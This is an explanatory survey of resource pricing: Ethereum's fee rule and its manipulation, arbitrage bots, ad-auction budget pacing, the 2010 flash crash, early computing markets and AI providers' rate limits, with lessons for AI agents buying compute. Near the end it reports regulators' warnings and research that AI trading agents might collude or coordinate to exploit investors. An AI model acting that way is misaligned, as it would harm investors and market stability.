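The tip goes to the block producer, whom the network picks to assemble the next block, and helps determine which transactions are included when a block is full. The network destroys the base fee. If producers kept it, they could privately refund part of it to favoured users, and the official price would no longer reliably show what users pay.

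### Shorter waits at similar prices

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared roughly two weeks before the change with two weeks shortly after it. They used four computers in North America and Europe to record when each transaction first appeared, then measured how long it waited for a block. In a typical block, the median wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds. Users who kept the old bidding format also waited less. When they extended the data to late October 2021, the reduction was 41 percent.

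Fees barely changed at first, then rose about two weeks later for reasons the study could not establish. Roughgarden had predicted that no fee rule would substantially lower average fees, because persistently high fees mean people want more computing than the network can supply.

The new rule made overpaying less likely. Users of the new format paid a median of 45 gwei, while those who kept the old format, which charged their whole bid even when the base fee was low, paid 54. Early adopters may also have been more skilled, which would explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues think easier bidding and variable block sizes explain the shorter waits. After the change, about 20 percent of blocks were full, holding twice what the old limit allowed.

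### Swings between full and empty blocks

Before the change took effect, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* that the base fee may never settle, even if demand stays constant. In one example, a block holds 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 transactions arrive for every block, with values spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract exactly 500 of them, but a fee of 220 attracts enough to fill the block, and a fee above 230 attracts none. A 12.5 percent step can jump over this range. A fee of 215 fills the block, so the fee rises to 242 and the next block is empty. The fee then falls to 212, and the block after that is full.

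A paper on Ethereum's transaction fee proves that the fee ends up within 12.5 percent of the level that balances demand. However, for any step size, some sets of user values make the fee chaotic. Two fees that start almost equal can later move far apart, so nobody can predict the fee's path in practice. The fee settles more easily when users value their transactions differently. If the values are evenly spread and just enough transactions arrive to fill each block, the paper's formula guarantees that Ethereum's fee will settle when the gap between the highest and lowest value is at least 14 percent of the average. AI agents that run on the same model and do similar work could have values closer together than that.

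*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) found swings in block size in the first month of data. During 450 blocks of fairly steady demand on 14 August 2021, blocks varied from almost empty to full while the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei.

The swings hardly affect average use. A full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee at 1.125 × 0.875, or 98.4 percent of its earlier level. If all blocks were either full or empty, about 53 percent would have to be full to keep the fee steady over time, and average use would then be about 6 percent above the target. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the long-run average cannot exceed the target by more than this. The actual excess was about 2.9 percent at first and 2.0 percent after Ethereum changed how it picks block producers. Unlike the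 resource in the two-agent example, Ethereum can tolerate such swings because even its fullest blocks are within the hard cap.

Sudden surges in demand are harder to handle. Just before that steady period, a sale of digital collectibles raised the average gas price from 41 to 1,360 gwei per unit within two blocks. The base fee would have needed about 30 full blocks to rise that much. Until it caught up, users competed through tips, much as they had in the old auction. The producer of the second block earned 45.6 ether, while producers of most blocks earned about 2.

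Reijsbergen and colleagues propose a step size that stays small while demand is steady and grows during a rush. They adjust it with the kind of rule TCP uses for its window. In their simulations, this damped the swings and let the fee catch up faster.

### Block producers that lower the fee

Roughgarden concluded that producers who care only about their current block do best by following the rules. He also thought that manipulating the base fee over a longer period would be no more tempting than under the old auction. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues found in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) that such manipulation could be profitable for a producer that expects to be picked often to produce blocks.

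Suppose the base fee is 100 and the usual tip is 4. A block producer that follows the rules earns 4 per unit of gas. If it publishes an empty block, it earns nothing, but the next base fee falls to 87.5. If the network picks the same producer again, users can offer it a tip of 14.5 and still pay 2 less than before. The producer fills this second block only to the target, which keeps the base fee low. This is profitable if its chance of being picked again is above 4/14.5, or about 28 percent. Azouvi and colleagues noted that one participant already had more than 30 percent of the selection power. Smaller producers could sometimes gain by joining in, even without an agreement.

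This calculation assumes steady demand and users who pass most of their savings on as tips. If tips were normally higher, the empty block would be more costly and the manipulation less attractive. But the problem could arise wherever the seller controls the usage measurement that sets the price. Power companies in California withheld supply to raise a price they received, whereas a block producer withholds space to lower a fee it does not receive, so that it can collect more in tips.

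### One price for several resources

Gas combines computation, bandwidth and storage at fixed exchange rates. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (Diamandis, Evans and colleagues, 2022) explains why this wastes capacity. When computation fills the blocks, the price of gas rises even for transactions that mainly need bandwidth, and some users don't submit them even though bandwidth is idle. Wrong exchange rates also make the network easier to attack. In September 2016, an attacker slowed the network by exploiting one underpriced operation, and developers raised its gas cost a month later.

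Diamandis and colleagues instead give each resource its own dual price. Their imagined designer maximises the total value of transactions minus the network's cost of handling them. Nobody knows these values, but the Lagrangian splits the problem in two, much as it did for the computing agents. Users and block producers choose the transactions that are worth more than their fees, and the network raises or lowers each price according to how much of that resource the last block used. At the right prices, each price equals the network's cost of supplying one more unit of that resource.

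In a small example from Wu, Leonardos and colleagues, computation and new storage each have a target of 2 units of gas per block, and demand for storage responds more strongly to price. At a shared fee of 1, storage reaches its target but computation uses only 1 unit. Lowering the fee to 1/16 would raise computation to 2 units but storage to 8, four times its target. With separate fees of 1 for storage and 1/16 for computation, both meet their targets.

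A study of two increases in Ethereum's block limit in 2025, after which fees fell, measured how demand actually responds to price. For each 1 percent fall in the fee, use of new storage rose by about 0.34 percent and use of computation by only 0.12 percent. At that rate, the fee would have to more than double to reduce computation by 10 percent. Programs can respond to a price within seconds, but their response may still be small.

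In simulations based on these estimates, separate fees allowed 4 to 34 percent more computation than a single fee at similarly low congestion. The estimates assume that demand for each resource depends only on its own price. This assumption cannot be tested with Ethereum's past data because the relative prices had never changed.

Separate prices also do not make the resources independent. Running a transaction produces data that the network must send with the block, so computation and bandwidth are partly complements. When a block reaches its data limit, computing capacity can stay idle however low its price is. A cluster that sells processors and data links separately would face the same problem.

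Ethereum is moving in stages toward separate prices for different resources. Its planned Glamsterdam upgrade would meter new storage separately but keep a single base fee, which would follow whichever meter showed more use. A later proposal would give computation, data and storage their own fees.

### Bots that fill cheap capacity

Much of Ethereum's activity now takes place on rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and post the data to Ethereum. In 2024, the Dencun upgrade made rollups even cheaper by giving their data its own space and price. *It's time to talk about L2 MEV* reports that failed transactions became more common after the upgrade, particularly on the rollups Base, Arbitrum and OP Mainnet.

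Many failed attempts come from arbitrage bots, which look for a token that costs less on one exchange than on another. On Base, pending trades are private, so a bot cannot see a price gap until the block that created it is finished, and by then a competitor has taken the profit. Bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. Each transaction checks prices on many exchanges while it runs and trades only if it finds a gap.

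Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, a 2025 study by a company that builds auctions for such trading, examined one bot that failed about 350 times for every success. It used about 132 million gas per successful trade, although the trade itself could take as little as 200,000. Such bots used about 57 percent of gas on OP Mainnet but paid 9 percent of fees, and on Base they used 56 percent of gas and paid 14 percent of fees.

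Spam took up most of the capacity that Base added. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which 12 million served other transactions. Over the next four months, the total grew by 11 million, while the non-spam part stayed about the same. Non-spam traffic began to grow again after February 2025, when speculative trading declined, so the bots' share depended on market conditions as well as on the fee. Two operators accounted for more than 80 percent of the spam on Base.

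Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. Other studies also found heavy bot use, but their figures depend on the definition and period. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* estimates that this kind of arbitrage used 51 percent of gas on Base, 55 percent on OP Mainnet and 7 percent on Arbitrum in early 2025. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* found that spam used about a quarter of gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025.

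These bots respond to the price as the theory expects. If a price gap is worth $3.50 and one attempt in 350 succeeds, each attempt is worth a cent on average, and a bot keeps trying as long as an attempt costs less than that. If the cost falls to half a cent, the bot breaks even with only one success in 700 attempts. The waste arises because the bots are competing for the same trade. A second bot that wins it gains $3.50, but mostly at the first bot's expense. The dual price leads to the best total only if the amount an agent will pay reflects what its use adds for everyone, which isn't the case when bots race for the same trade.

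In April 2022, bots racing to buy new digital collectibles flooded Solana, a separate low-fee blockchain, with so many transactions that it stopped for about seven hours. Its developers then introduced priority fees, which let users pay for earlier processing, and began rationing the traffic the network accepts from different sources. Diamandis and colleagues describe a proposal from Solana's developers to price each account separately, so that a rush for one popular item would not raise the fee for everyone else.

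These changes did not end the waste. Digital Money Box's *MEV Bots Now Clog Blockchains Faster Than They Can Scale, Flashbots Warns* quotes a 2025 social media post estimating that arbitrage bots' failed transactions used about 40 percent of Solana's computing capacity and paid about 7 percent of its fees.

### Who can afford to stay

A higher fee would discourage failed attempts, but it would also push out users with less money. During the collectibles sale on Ethereum in August 2021, buyers willing to pay at most 200 gwei had little chance against those paying over 1,000. On Base, customers of one popular trading bot paid about 43 times as much per unit of gas as other users. Ordinary payments there still cost about a cent, but Flashbots argues that constant demand from bots keeps the fee too high for uses that need almost free transactions, such as tiny payments between AI agents.

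Flashbots would instead let bots see pending trades inside protected hardware that prevents them from trading ahead of users. The bots could then search for price gaps without using the blockchain, and bid money for the place right after a trade. This would replace hundreds of attempts with one bid, but the system would take time to run, which limits how quickly the network can produce blocks. Flashbots also has a commercial interest in the idea. Another option is a minimum fee. *To Wait or To Probe*, a later Flashbots study of Base, examines how such minimums affect which types of bot can remain profitable.

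AI agents looking for a free processor could cause similar waste by repeatedly sending requests, hoping one succeeds. A cluster operator could publish the available capacity on a separate server, so agents could check it without using the processors they want to book. Agents would then have less reason to guess, but those with the most money could still outbid the rest. The equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would address this if the operator can stop one owner from collecting many budgets under different names.

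## Money as the limited resource: advertising budgets and the 2010 flash crash

Programs that bid with a fixed budget are already normal in online advertising. When someone opens a page, the platform auctions the ad space, and a typical advertiser takes part in many thousands of these auctions a day. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, report that automated bidding programs now control nearly all the money advertisers spend this way. These programs reliably stay within budget. Financial markets also consist largely of automated traders with limits on what they can spend or lose, but on 6 May 2010 such traders helped drive US share prices down and back up within half an hour.

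### How a program paces its spending

A program that bids the full value of every ad may run out of money by noon. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, proposed that it lower all its bids by the same proportion instead. The program wants the highest total value minus payments without exceeding its budget. The Lagrangian replaces the budget limit with a charge of m for each dollar spent. An ad worth v that costs p then contributes

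v − p − m × p = v − (1 + m) × p,

so it is worth buying if p is below v/(1 + m). In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a program's own bid decides only whether it wins. By bidding v/(1 + m), it wins exactly the ads that are worth buying.

The program finds m by trial and error. After each auction, it compares its payment with its plan, which is the budget divided by the number of auctions:

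new m = max(0, m + step × (payment − planned payment)).

This is the price update rule with one program's spending in place of total use. Suppose a program has $300 for 300 auctions, so it plans to spend $1 on each. Every ad is worth $4 to the advertiser. The highest rival bid is $1, $2 and $3 in turn, and the step is 0.1.

| Auction | m | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | Next m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
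| 1 | 0 | $4.00 | $1 | $1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | $4.00 | $2 | $2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $3.64 | $3 | $3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | $3.08 | $1 | $1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | $3.08 | $2 | $2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | $2.86 | $3 | $0 | 0.3 |

From then on, the last three rows repeat. The program buys the $1 and $2 ads, loses the $3 ones and spends $1 per auction on average. It ends up with almost 200 ads. If it had bid $4 every time, it would have bought 150 ads in the first 150 auctions and then run out of money. If it had entered only a random half of the auctions, which is called throttling, it would also have bought about 150.

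The multiplier m is the dual price of the program's own budget, meaning the net gain from one more dollar to spend. That dollar would buy a third of a $3 ad, and that third is worth $1.33, so the gain is about 33 cents and m stays between 0.3 and 0.4. Each program sets its own m, which is hidden from its rivals.

The rule holds spending only approximately to the budget. Each dollar over plan raises m by 0.1, so an m of 0.3 means the program is $3 over plan, and it runs out of money slightly before the last auction. This error stays small however long the campaign lasts, provided m doesn't keep growing. The account balance is the hard cap, because a program cannot bid more than it has left.

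### What the rule guarantees

Researchers judge a pacing program by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned with the best fixed m, chosen in hindsight. Balseiro and Gur proved that regret in second-price auctions grows only as the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, the average regret per auction is a tenth as large. The proof assumes that conditions follow the same probabilities throughout and that spending responds to m in a way that meets some technical conditions.

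Gaitonde and colleagues extended the analysis to many other kinds of auction, including those in which winners pay their own bids. Under their weaker bound, cutting the average loss tenfold takes ten thousand times as many auctions. If rivals can change their bids in any way, no program can guarantee low regret, because the right choice between spending now and saving for cheaper ads later depends on bids it cannot predict.

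Low regret for each bidder does not ensure a good overall result. Gaitonde and colleagues measure the overall result by liquid welfare, which counts the value each bidder receives only up to the size of its budget. They prove that if every bidder uses the pacing rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the best possible, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. The bidders' values may be correlated within an auction, but must be independent from one auction to the next and always come from the same distribution. The result holds even if the multipliers never settle, which is useful because a set of multipliers that balances everyone's budget in second-price auctions can be too hard to compute.

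Half the welfare can be lost, as this example shows. Bidder A has $500 for 1,000 auctions and values every ad at $1. Bidder B has plenty of money but wants only every second ad, which it values at 99 cents. A outbids B each time, paying 99 cents for those ads and nothing for the rest. A spends only $495 in total, so its m never builds up. A's ads are worth $1,000 to it but count for only $500, its budget, and B gets nothing. If B had won the ads it wanted, liquid welfare would have been $995.

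By plain value, though, the first outcome is slightly better, at $1,000 against $995. Liquid welfare doesn't count a need that an agent can't pay for. A platform that gave AI agents unequal budgets could therefore score well on this measure while leaving the most useful work undone.

Gaitonde and colleagues also compared the rule with Adam, a common method for tuning neural networks, in simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing. Adam reduced regret more than the rule did but lowered liquid welfare, so an advertiser may prefer a program that makes the whole market less efficient.

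Later work covers more realistic goals and auctions. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) extends the guarantee of half the best possible welfare to advertisers that also require a minimum return on their spending. The December 2025 version of Gaitonde and colleagues' paper extends their results to several other learning rules. Golrezaei and Sahoo's *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* studies a single bidder that buys several units at once and pays what it bids, much as an agent might buy processor time. Their program's average regret also shrinks toward zero.

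### Budgets do not prevent overcharging

A budget limits a program's spending but doesn't stop others from raising the prices it pays. Suppose the platform in the first example secretly adds a fake bid just below the program's own, so the program always pays about what it bids. The program's m rises until it bids about $2, and its $300 buys about 150 ads instead of almost 200. To the program, the fake bids look like more competition. A rival could do the same by bidding just under the program, but it would risk winning ads it doesn't want.

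The platform has an incentive to do this because it often runs the bidding program and receives the money. If winners pay their own bids, a fake bid below the winning one has no effect. For such auctions, *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2018) also found that essentially only one set of multipliers balances all the budgets. However, paying their own bids gives bidders a reason to bid less than an ad is worth to them.

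### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was worth over $50,000 in May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US stock and futures markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes it in detail.

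Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. When the company had last sold on this scale, it used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

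Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb during the 2010 flash crash. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. If other programs then trade the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, even though no new investor wants to hold them.

This is close to what happened. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold many contracts, at first bought about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell 3 percent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

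Meanwhile, other buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), which describes the SEC's investigation, reports that traders were offering to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. Traders had little warning because they watched offers near the current price most closely, and those had stayed steady for most of the day.

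At 2:45:28, a CME safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to recover. The selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold roughly 40,000 contracts after the pause, compared with 35,000 before it.

The fall had already spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to resume, and many did not trust the prices or had reached their limits on losses or holdings. Some remaining sell orders matched "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post only to meet a duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and others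 at $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled them.

Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent one minute and 36 percent the next, then rose more than 25 percent in five minutes. Berman found it striking that nobody would spend about $25 million to buy them at the 23 percent discount. Many traders took the low price, which would normally attract buyers, as a sign of faulty data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Minnesota's drivers may have similarly taken a high toll as a sign of a traffic jam ahead.

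### The dispute over the cause

The regulators said the selling program played a leading role in the crash. Many people identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash, because the program sold more contracts while prices were recovering than while they were falling.

The other main suspected cause is high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The 16 most active fast-trading accounts responded to price changes during the crash as they had earlier, tending to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. Long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term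 investors bought. The fast traders could not have absorbed a gap of that size, so the crash could have happened without them behaving abnormally. Berman similarly concluded that fast traders in shares did not seem to start the selling, but joined it.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, find suggestive evidence that traders were no longer keeping prices in line as they normally do, by buying in one market and selling in another. This breakdown would have left the large seller dependent on buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

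In 2015, the CFTC accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes his software, which placed four to six very large orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all contracts on offer. The program changed them more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded.

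Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers and agreed to pay more than $38 million. In a separate criminal case, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's orders may have made a fragile market worse, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the crash. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall, and he also manipulated the E-mini on at least 11 other days. Researchers who studied the full record of orders thought it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. Still, Sarao misrepresented supply with his orders, just as Enron had misrepresented demand with its schedules.

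### Why limits on each trader were not enough

An advertising budget limits one program's spending, and the platform can enforce it on one account. When that program runs out of money, its rivals face less competition and get cheaper ads. In the 2010 flash crash, trading firms' limits on losses and holdings protected the firms that set them. But each firm that stopped trading left fewer buyers, which made prices fall faster and brought other firms closer to their own limits.

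The price update rule assumes that the capacity limit stays fixed while the price moves. A financial market's liquidity, its capacity to absorb sales, depends on how willing other traders are to buy. On 6 May 2010, traders became less willing to buy as the price fell. A market in which AI agents sell spare processor time to one another could have the same weakness. If every agent withdraws its offers when prices move unusually fast, buyers could find nothing for sale while thousands of processors sit idle.

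Applying the advertising rule to each trading program would not have solved this. A program that slows its spending when it is ahead of plan protects its own budget, but it has no information about how many others are slowing at the same time.

### Pausing the whole market

The CME's pause stopped everyone at once, whereas share-trading firms stopped at different times and under different rules. The simultaneous stop probably helped, because buyers could return together and the reopening auction could match their orders with the waiting sell orders. But the price might have recovered soon anyway, so we can't tell from one recovery how much the pause helped.

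Within months, the SEC approved a trial of uniform trading pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent in five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Berman reported that about a dozen shares had triggered the pauses by October 2010. Regulators were also considering price bands, which would block trades outside a set range but let trading continue within it.

A pause cannot restore a price if traders still want to sell. On 24 August 2015, the E-mini fell 5 percent before the stock market opened, and its trading paused from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. According to an SEC account reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a fund that tracks the same index then opened 5.2 percent down.

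An operator selling computing power to AI agents could pause trading with less disruption than a stock exchange could. It could stop taking new orders for a few seconds while current jobs continue, and collect fresh bids before setting the next price. The operator would have to apply the pause to every agent, because any still trading could face the same shortage of buyers or sellers as in 2010.

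### Warnings about AI traders

In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that they might collude or threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

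Some official warnings about AI and markets concern other problems. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports warnings from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, and from US and Canadian regulators about high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak computer security. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on a different danger, in which well-informed AI traders coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising.

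The flash crash only partly supports the Bank's warnings about what could happen. It showed that firms with different software can withdraw together when their safety rules react to the same price moves. Agents built on one model could react even more similarly. But most of the programs in 2010 followed fixed rules, and an AI agent that could check the news and other markets might have recognised Procter & Gamble at a 23 percent discount as a bargain. Regulators could test this by putting current trading agents in a simulated market with the same large sale, then varying how many share a model.

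## Prices and quotas for computing power

Researchers have tried to sell computing power to programs as well as people since the 1980s. Their experiments resemble a market for AI agents more closely than any electricity grid or toll road does, but few lasted.

### Programs that bid for processor time

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that large computer systems could organise themselves as markets. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, described a design in which the owner of a processor sells each short slice of its time in a second-price auction.

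An ordinary auction works poorly here because a program that bids too little never runs, and it must be running to raise its bid. Miller and Drexler therefore let bids rise automatically. If the going price is 20 cents, a program whose bid starts at zero and rises by a cent a second gets its turn after about 20 seconds, provided its account can cover the bid. Rent for storing data would come from the fees its users paid, and the storage owner would delete any data whose rent was overdue.

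*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Owners of idle workstations auctioned slices of time, often a minute long, and scientific simulations bid for them. Each simulation received money at a steady rate and divided it among the copies of itself it started on other machines. Copies could not create money, so a simulation that spread further had less to spend on each machine. If a program needed more time than it had bought, it could buy more at the current price. If it didn't, the system shut it down.

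Running the market took up about 10 percent of the machines' capacity, and programs got processor time roughly in proportion to their money. But the price partly reflected how much money the administrators issued. When the programs received a total of 6 cents a second and six machines were for sale, the price settled at about 1 cent a second per machine. Auctions also made prices fluctuate. In one example, three bidders received $1, $2 and $3 per round, and the price swung between $3 and $8 although demand never changed. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested replacing the auction with a system that gives each program a share of the machine in proportion to its funding.

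*Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1998) describes a market for programs that move between computers with different owners. No owner could measure a program's total use, and the same problem arises when an AI agent buys from several companies. The system, D'Agents, gave each program a wallet to pay for everything it used, from processor time to screen space. The program stopped when the wallet was empty.

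The money consisted of digitally signed bills from a few banks that trusted one another. A seller sent each bill to the bank, which recorded it as spent and issued a new one, so no program could spend a bill twice. A resource manager on every machine set the price and decided which programs to admit, and other software enforced its decisions.

All of this existed only as an early prototype. In a simulated auction with eight programs, the poorest one waited so long that it left the market after a few purchases. Bredin and colleagues concluded that simple auctions favour wealthy programs too much.

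### Why these markets did not spread

By 2005, researchers had been proposing computing markets for decades, but hardly anyone used them. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was the difficulty of using these markets, not auction design.

Users had to predict what a job would need, sometimes days ahead. The job ran badly if they bought too little, and they lost to smaller bids if they asked for too much. They also had to decide what four hours of processor time was worth to them. Most markets used an invented currency. Heavy users ran out of it, others hoarded it, and the credit given to newcomers caused inflation. Real money would avoid much of this, but researchers disliked the idea of losing a machine to a richer colleague. Users also had to agree on whose work should come first,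 which they had not done.

*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two auctions that operated in practice, one for PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers that researchers shared. Some users could not accept the uncertainty of an auction. The designers responded by offering a higher "buy it now" price to people who wanted a machine at once and by taxing savings to discourage hoarding.

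Cloud computing later created an enormous market in computing power, but mostly a simpler one in which people rent machines at posted prices. AI agents could take over the tedious work of bidding. They would still have to predict their own needs, though, and Lin and colleagues found that leading models usually underestimate theirs.

### Google's internal auction

Google tried an internal market in the late 2000s. Its engineering teams had fixed quotas of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters, and some clusters were overcrowded while others had room. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes how the company gave teams budgets in an internal currency and let them buy, sell and swap quotas.

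A bid listed one or more bundles of resources and the most the team would pay for any one of them. A team could ask for processors, memory and disk together in one cluster, or the same bundle in another, without risking getting processors but no memory. Bidding on bundles accounts for complements (resources worth more together than apart), which cause trouble when agents must buy each resource separately.

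Software then ran the auction on the teams' behalf. It started from a minimum price for each resource and picked the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team. If the teams together wanted more of a resource than was for sale, the software raised that resource's price and picked again. A team dropped out once every bundle on its list cost more than its maximum.

Suppose an eastern and a western cluster each have room for one more bundle, and the prices start at $200 in the east and $300 in the west. Team A would accept either and pay up to $500. Team B needs the east, where its data is, and would pay up to $900. Both want the eastern bundle at first, so its price rises. Once it passes $300, team A switches to the western bundle, which is now cheaper. The auction ends with a bundle for each team and total demand within the limit. Google handed out the quotas only after the auction had settled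 the prices, so no team used any computing power while the price was still too low.

With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. It always finishes if each team only buys or only sells. If some teams do both, it can in rare cases run forever. A similar problem arose with Scarf's traders, who also paid for purchases with sales. The method searches for an allocation that promises no more capacity than exists, not for the most valuable one.

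Google ran six experimental auctions over several months. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers were to sell space in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their places in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, probably because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. Without the auctions, managers would have found it hard to tell which teams would move and which would pay to stay.

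Stokely and colleagues say that the market reduced shortages and surpluses, but they give no measurements of either. How much the bidding itself contributed is also unclear. Google set high minimum prices in crowded clusters and low ones in empty clusters, so many of the same teams might have moved in response to posted prices alone. Teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding and exaggerated requests.

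The price determined who received a quota, and the quota remained a hard cap. This fits Weitzman's argument for limiting quantities directly near a physical limit.

### Amazon's spot market

Amazon began selling spare cloud machines through a "spot market" in December 2009. Customers bid the most they would pay per hour, but everyone who got a machine paid the current spot price. If that price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon took the machine back.

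Amazon did not disclose how it calculated the spot price, which looked like the result of supply and demand. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues studied the published price histories and concluded that bids usually did not determine the price. Most of the time, Amazon probably used a hidden minimum price that moved at random within a narrow band. A program that treated every small rise as a sign of scarcity would therefore often have responded to random changes.

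In late 2017, Amazon stopped requiring bids and began adjusting prices gradually, based on longer-term trends in supply and demand, which made customers' bills more predictable. But a price that changes slowly cannot resolve a sudden shortage, so Amazon gives two minutes' warning and reclaims machines when it needs them, even from customers who would pay more to keep them.

### How AI companies ration access

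Companies that sell access to AI models combine posted prices with hard caps. The table lists some of the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in 2025.

| Rule | Type | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and tokens per minute (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Hard cap | The provider refuses further requests until the allowance refills |
| Weekly limits on subscriptions (Anthropic) | Hard cap | The agent waits, unless its owner pays for extra use |
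| Half price for batches of work due within 24 hours (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Price | Work that can wait costs less |
| Slower "flex" and faster "priority" service (OpenAI) | Price | The owner pays less or more depending on urgency |
| Discounts of 50 to 75 percent at night in China (DeepSeek, until September) | Price | The owner saves by moving work to quiet hours |

The companies fixed all these prices in advance, so none of them rose during an unexpected surge in demand. DeepSeek's discount worked like a time-of-use electricity tariff and could similarly cause a burst of activity when the cheap hours began.

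Anthropic introduced its weekly limits after some subscribers kept its coding agent running day and night for a flat monthly fee, which, like California's frozen electricity price, didn't rise when supply was short. The per-minute caps prevent a single customer from flooding the service, but they don't account for how urgent each request is. Customers who had spent more generally received higher limits, so a large company's trivial request could go ahead while a small company's urgent one waited.

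Customers' caps can also add up to more than the provider's capacity. Anthropic's system had a separate error message for when the whole service was overloaded, which it could send even to customers within their own limits.

### What the prices of 2026 measured

If the price of AI rose when computing was scarce and fell when it was plentiful, agents could use it to decide when to work. However, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one widely quoted price, the cost of renting GPUs, rose in 2026 while another, the price of tokens, fell.

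*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that two indexes of token prices fell by about half. An index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54 percent from late May, to less than $1 per million tokens in October. Another from the spending-management company Ramp, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 percent from its peak in late February.

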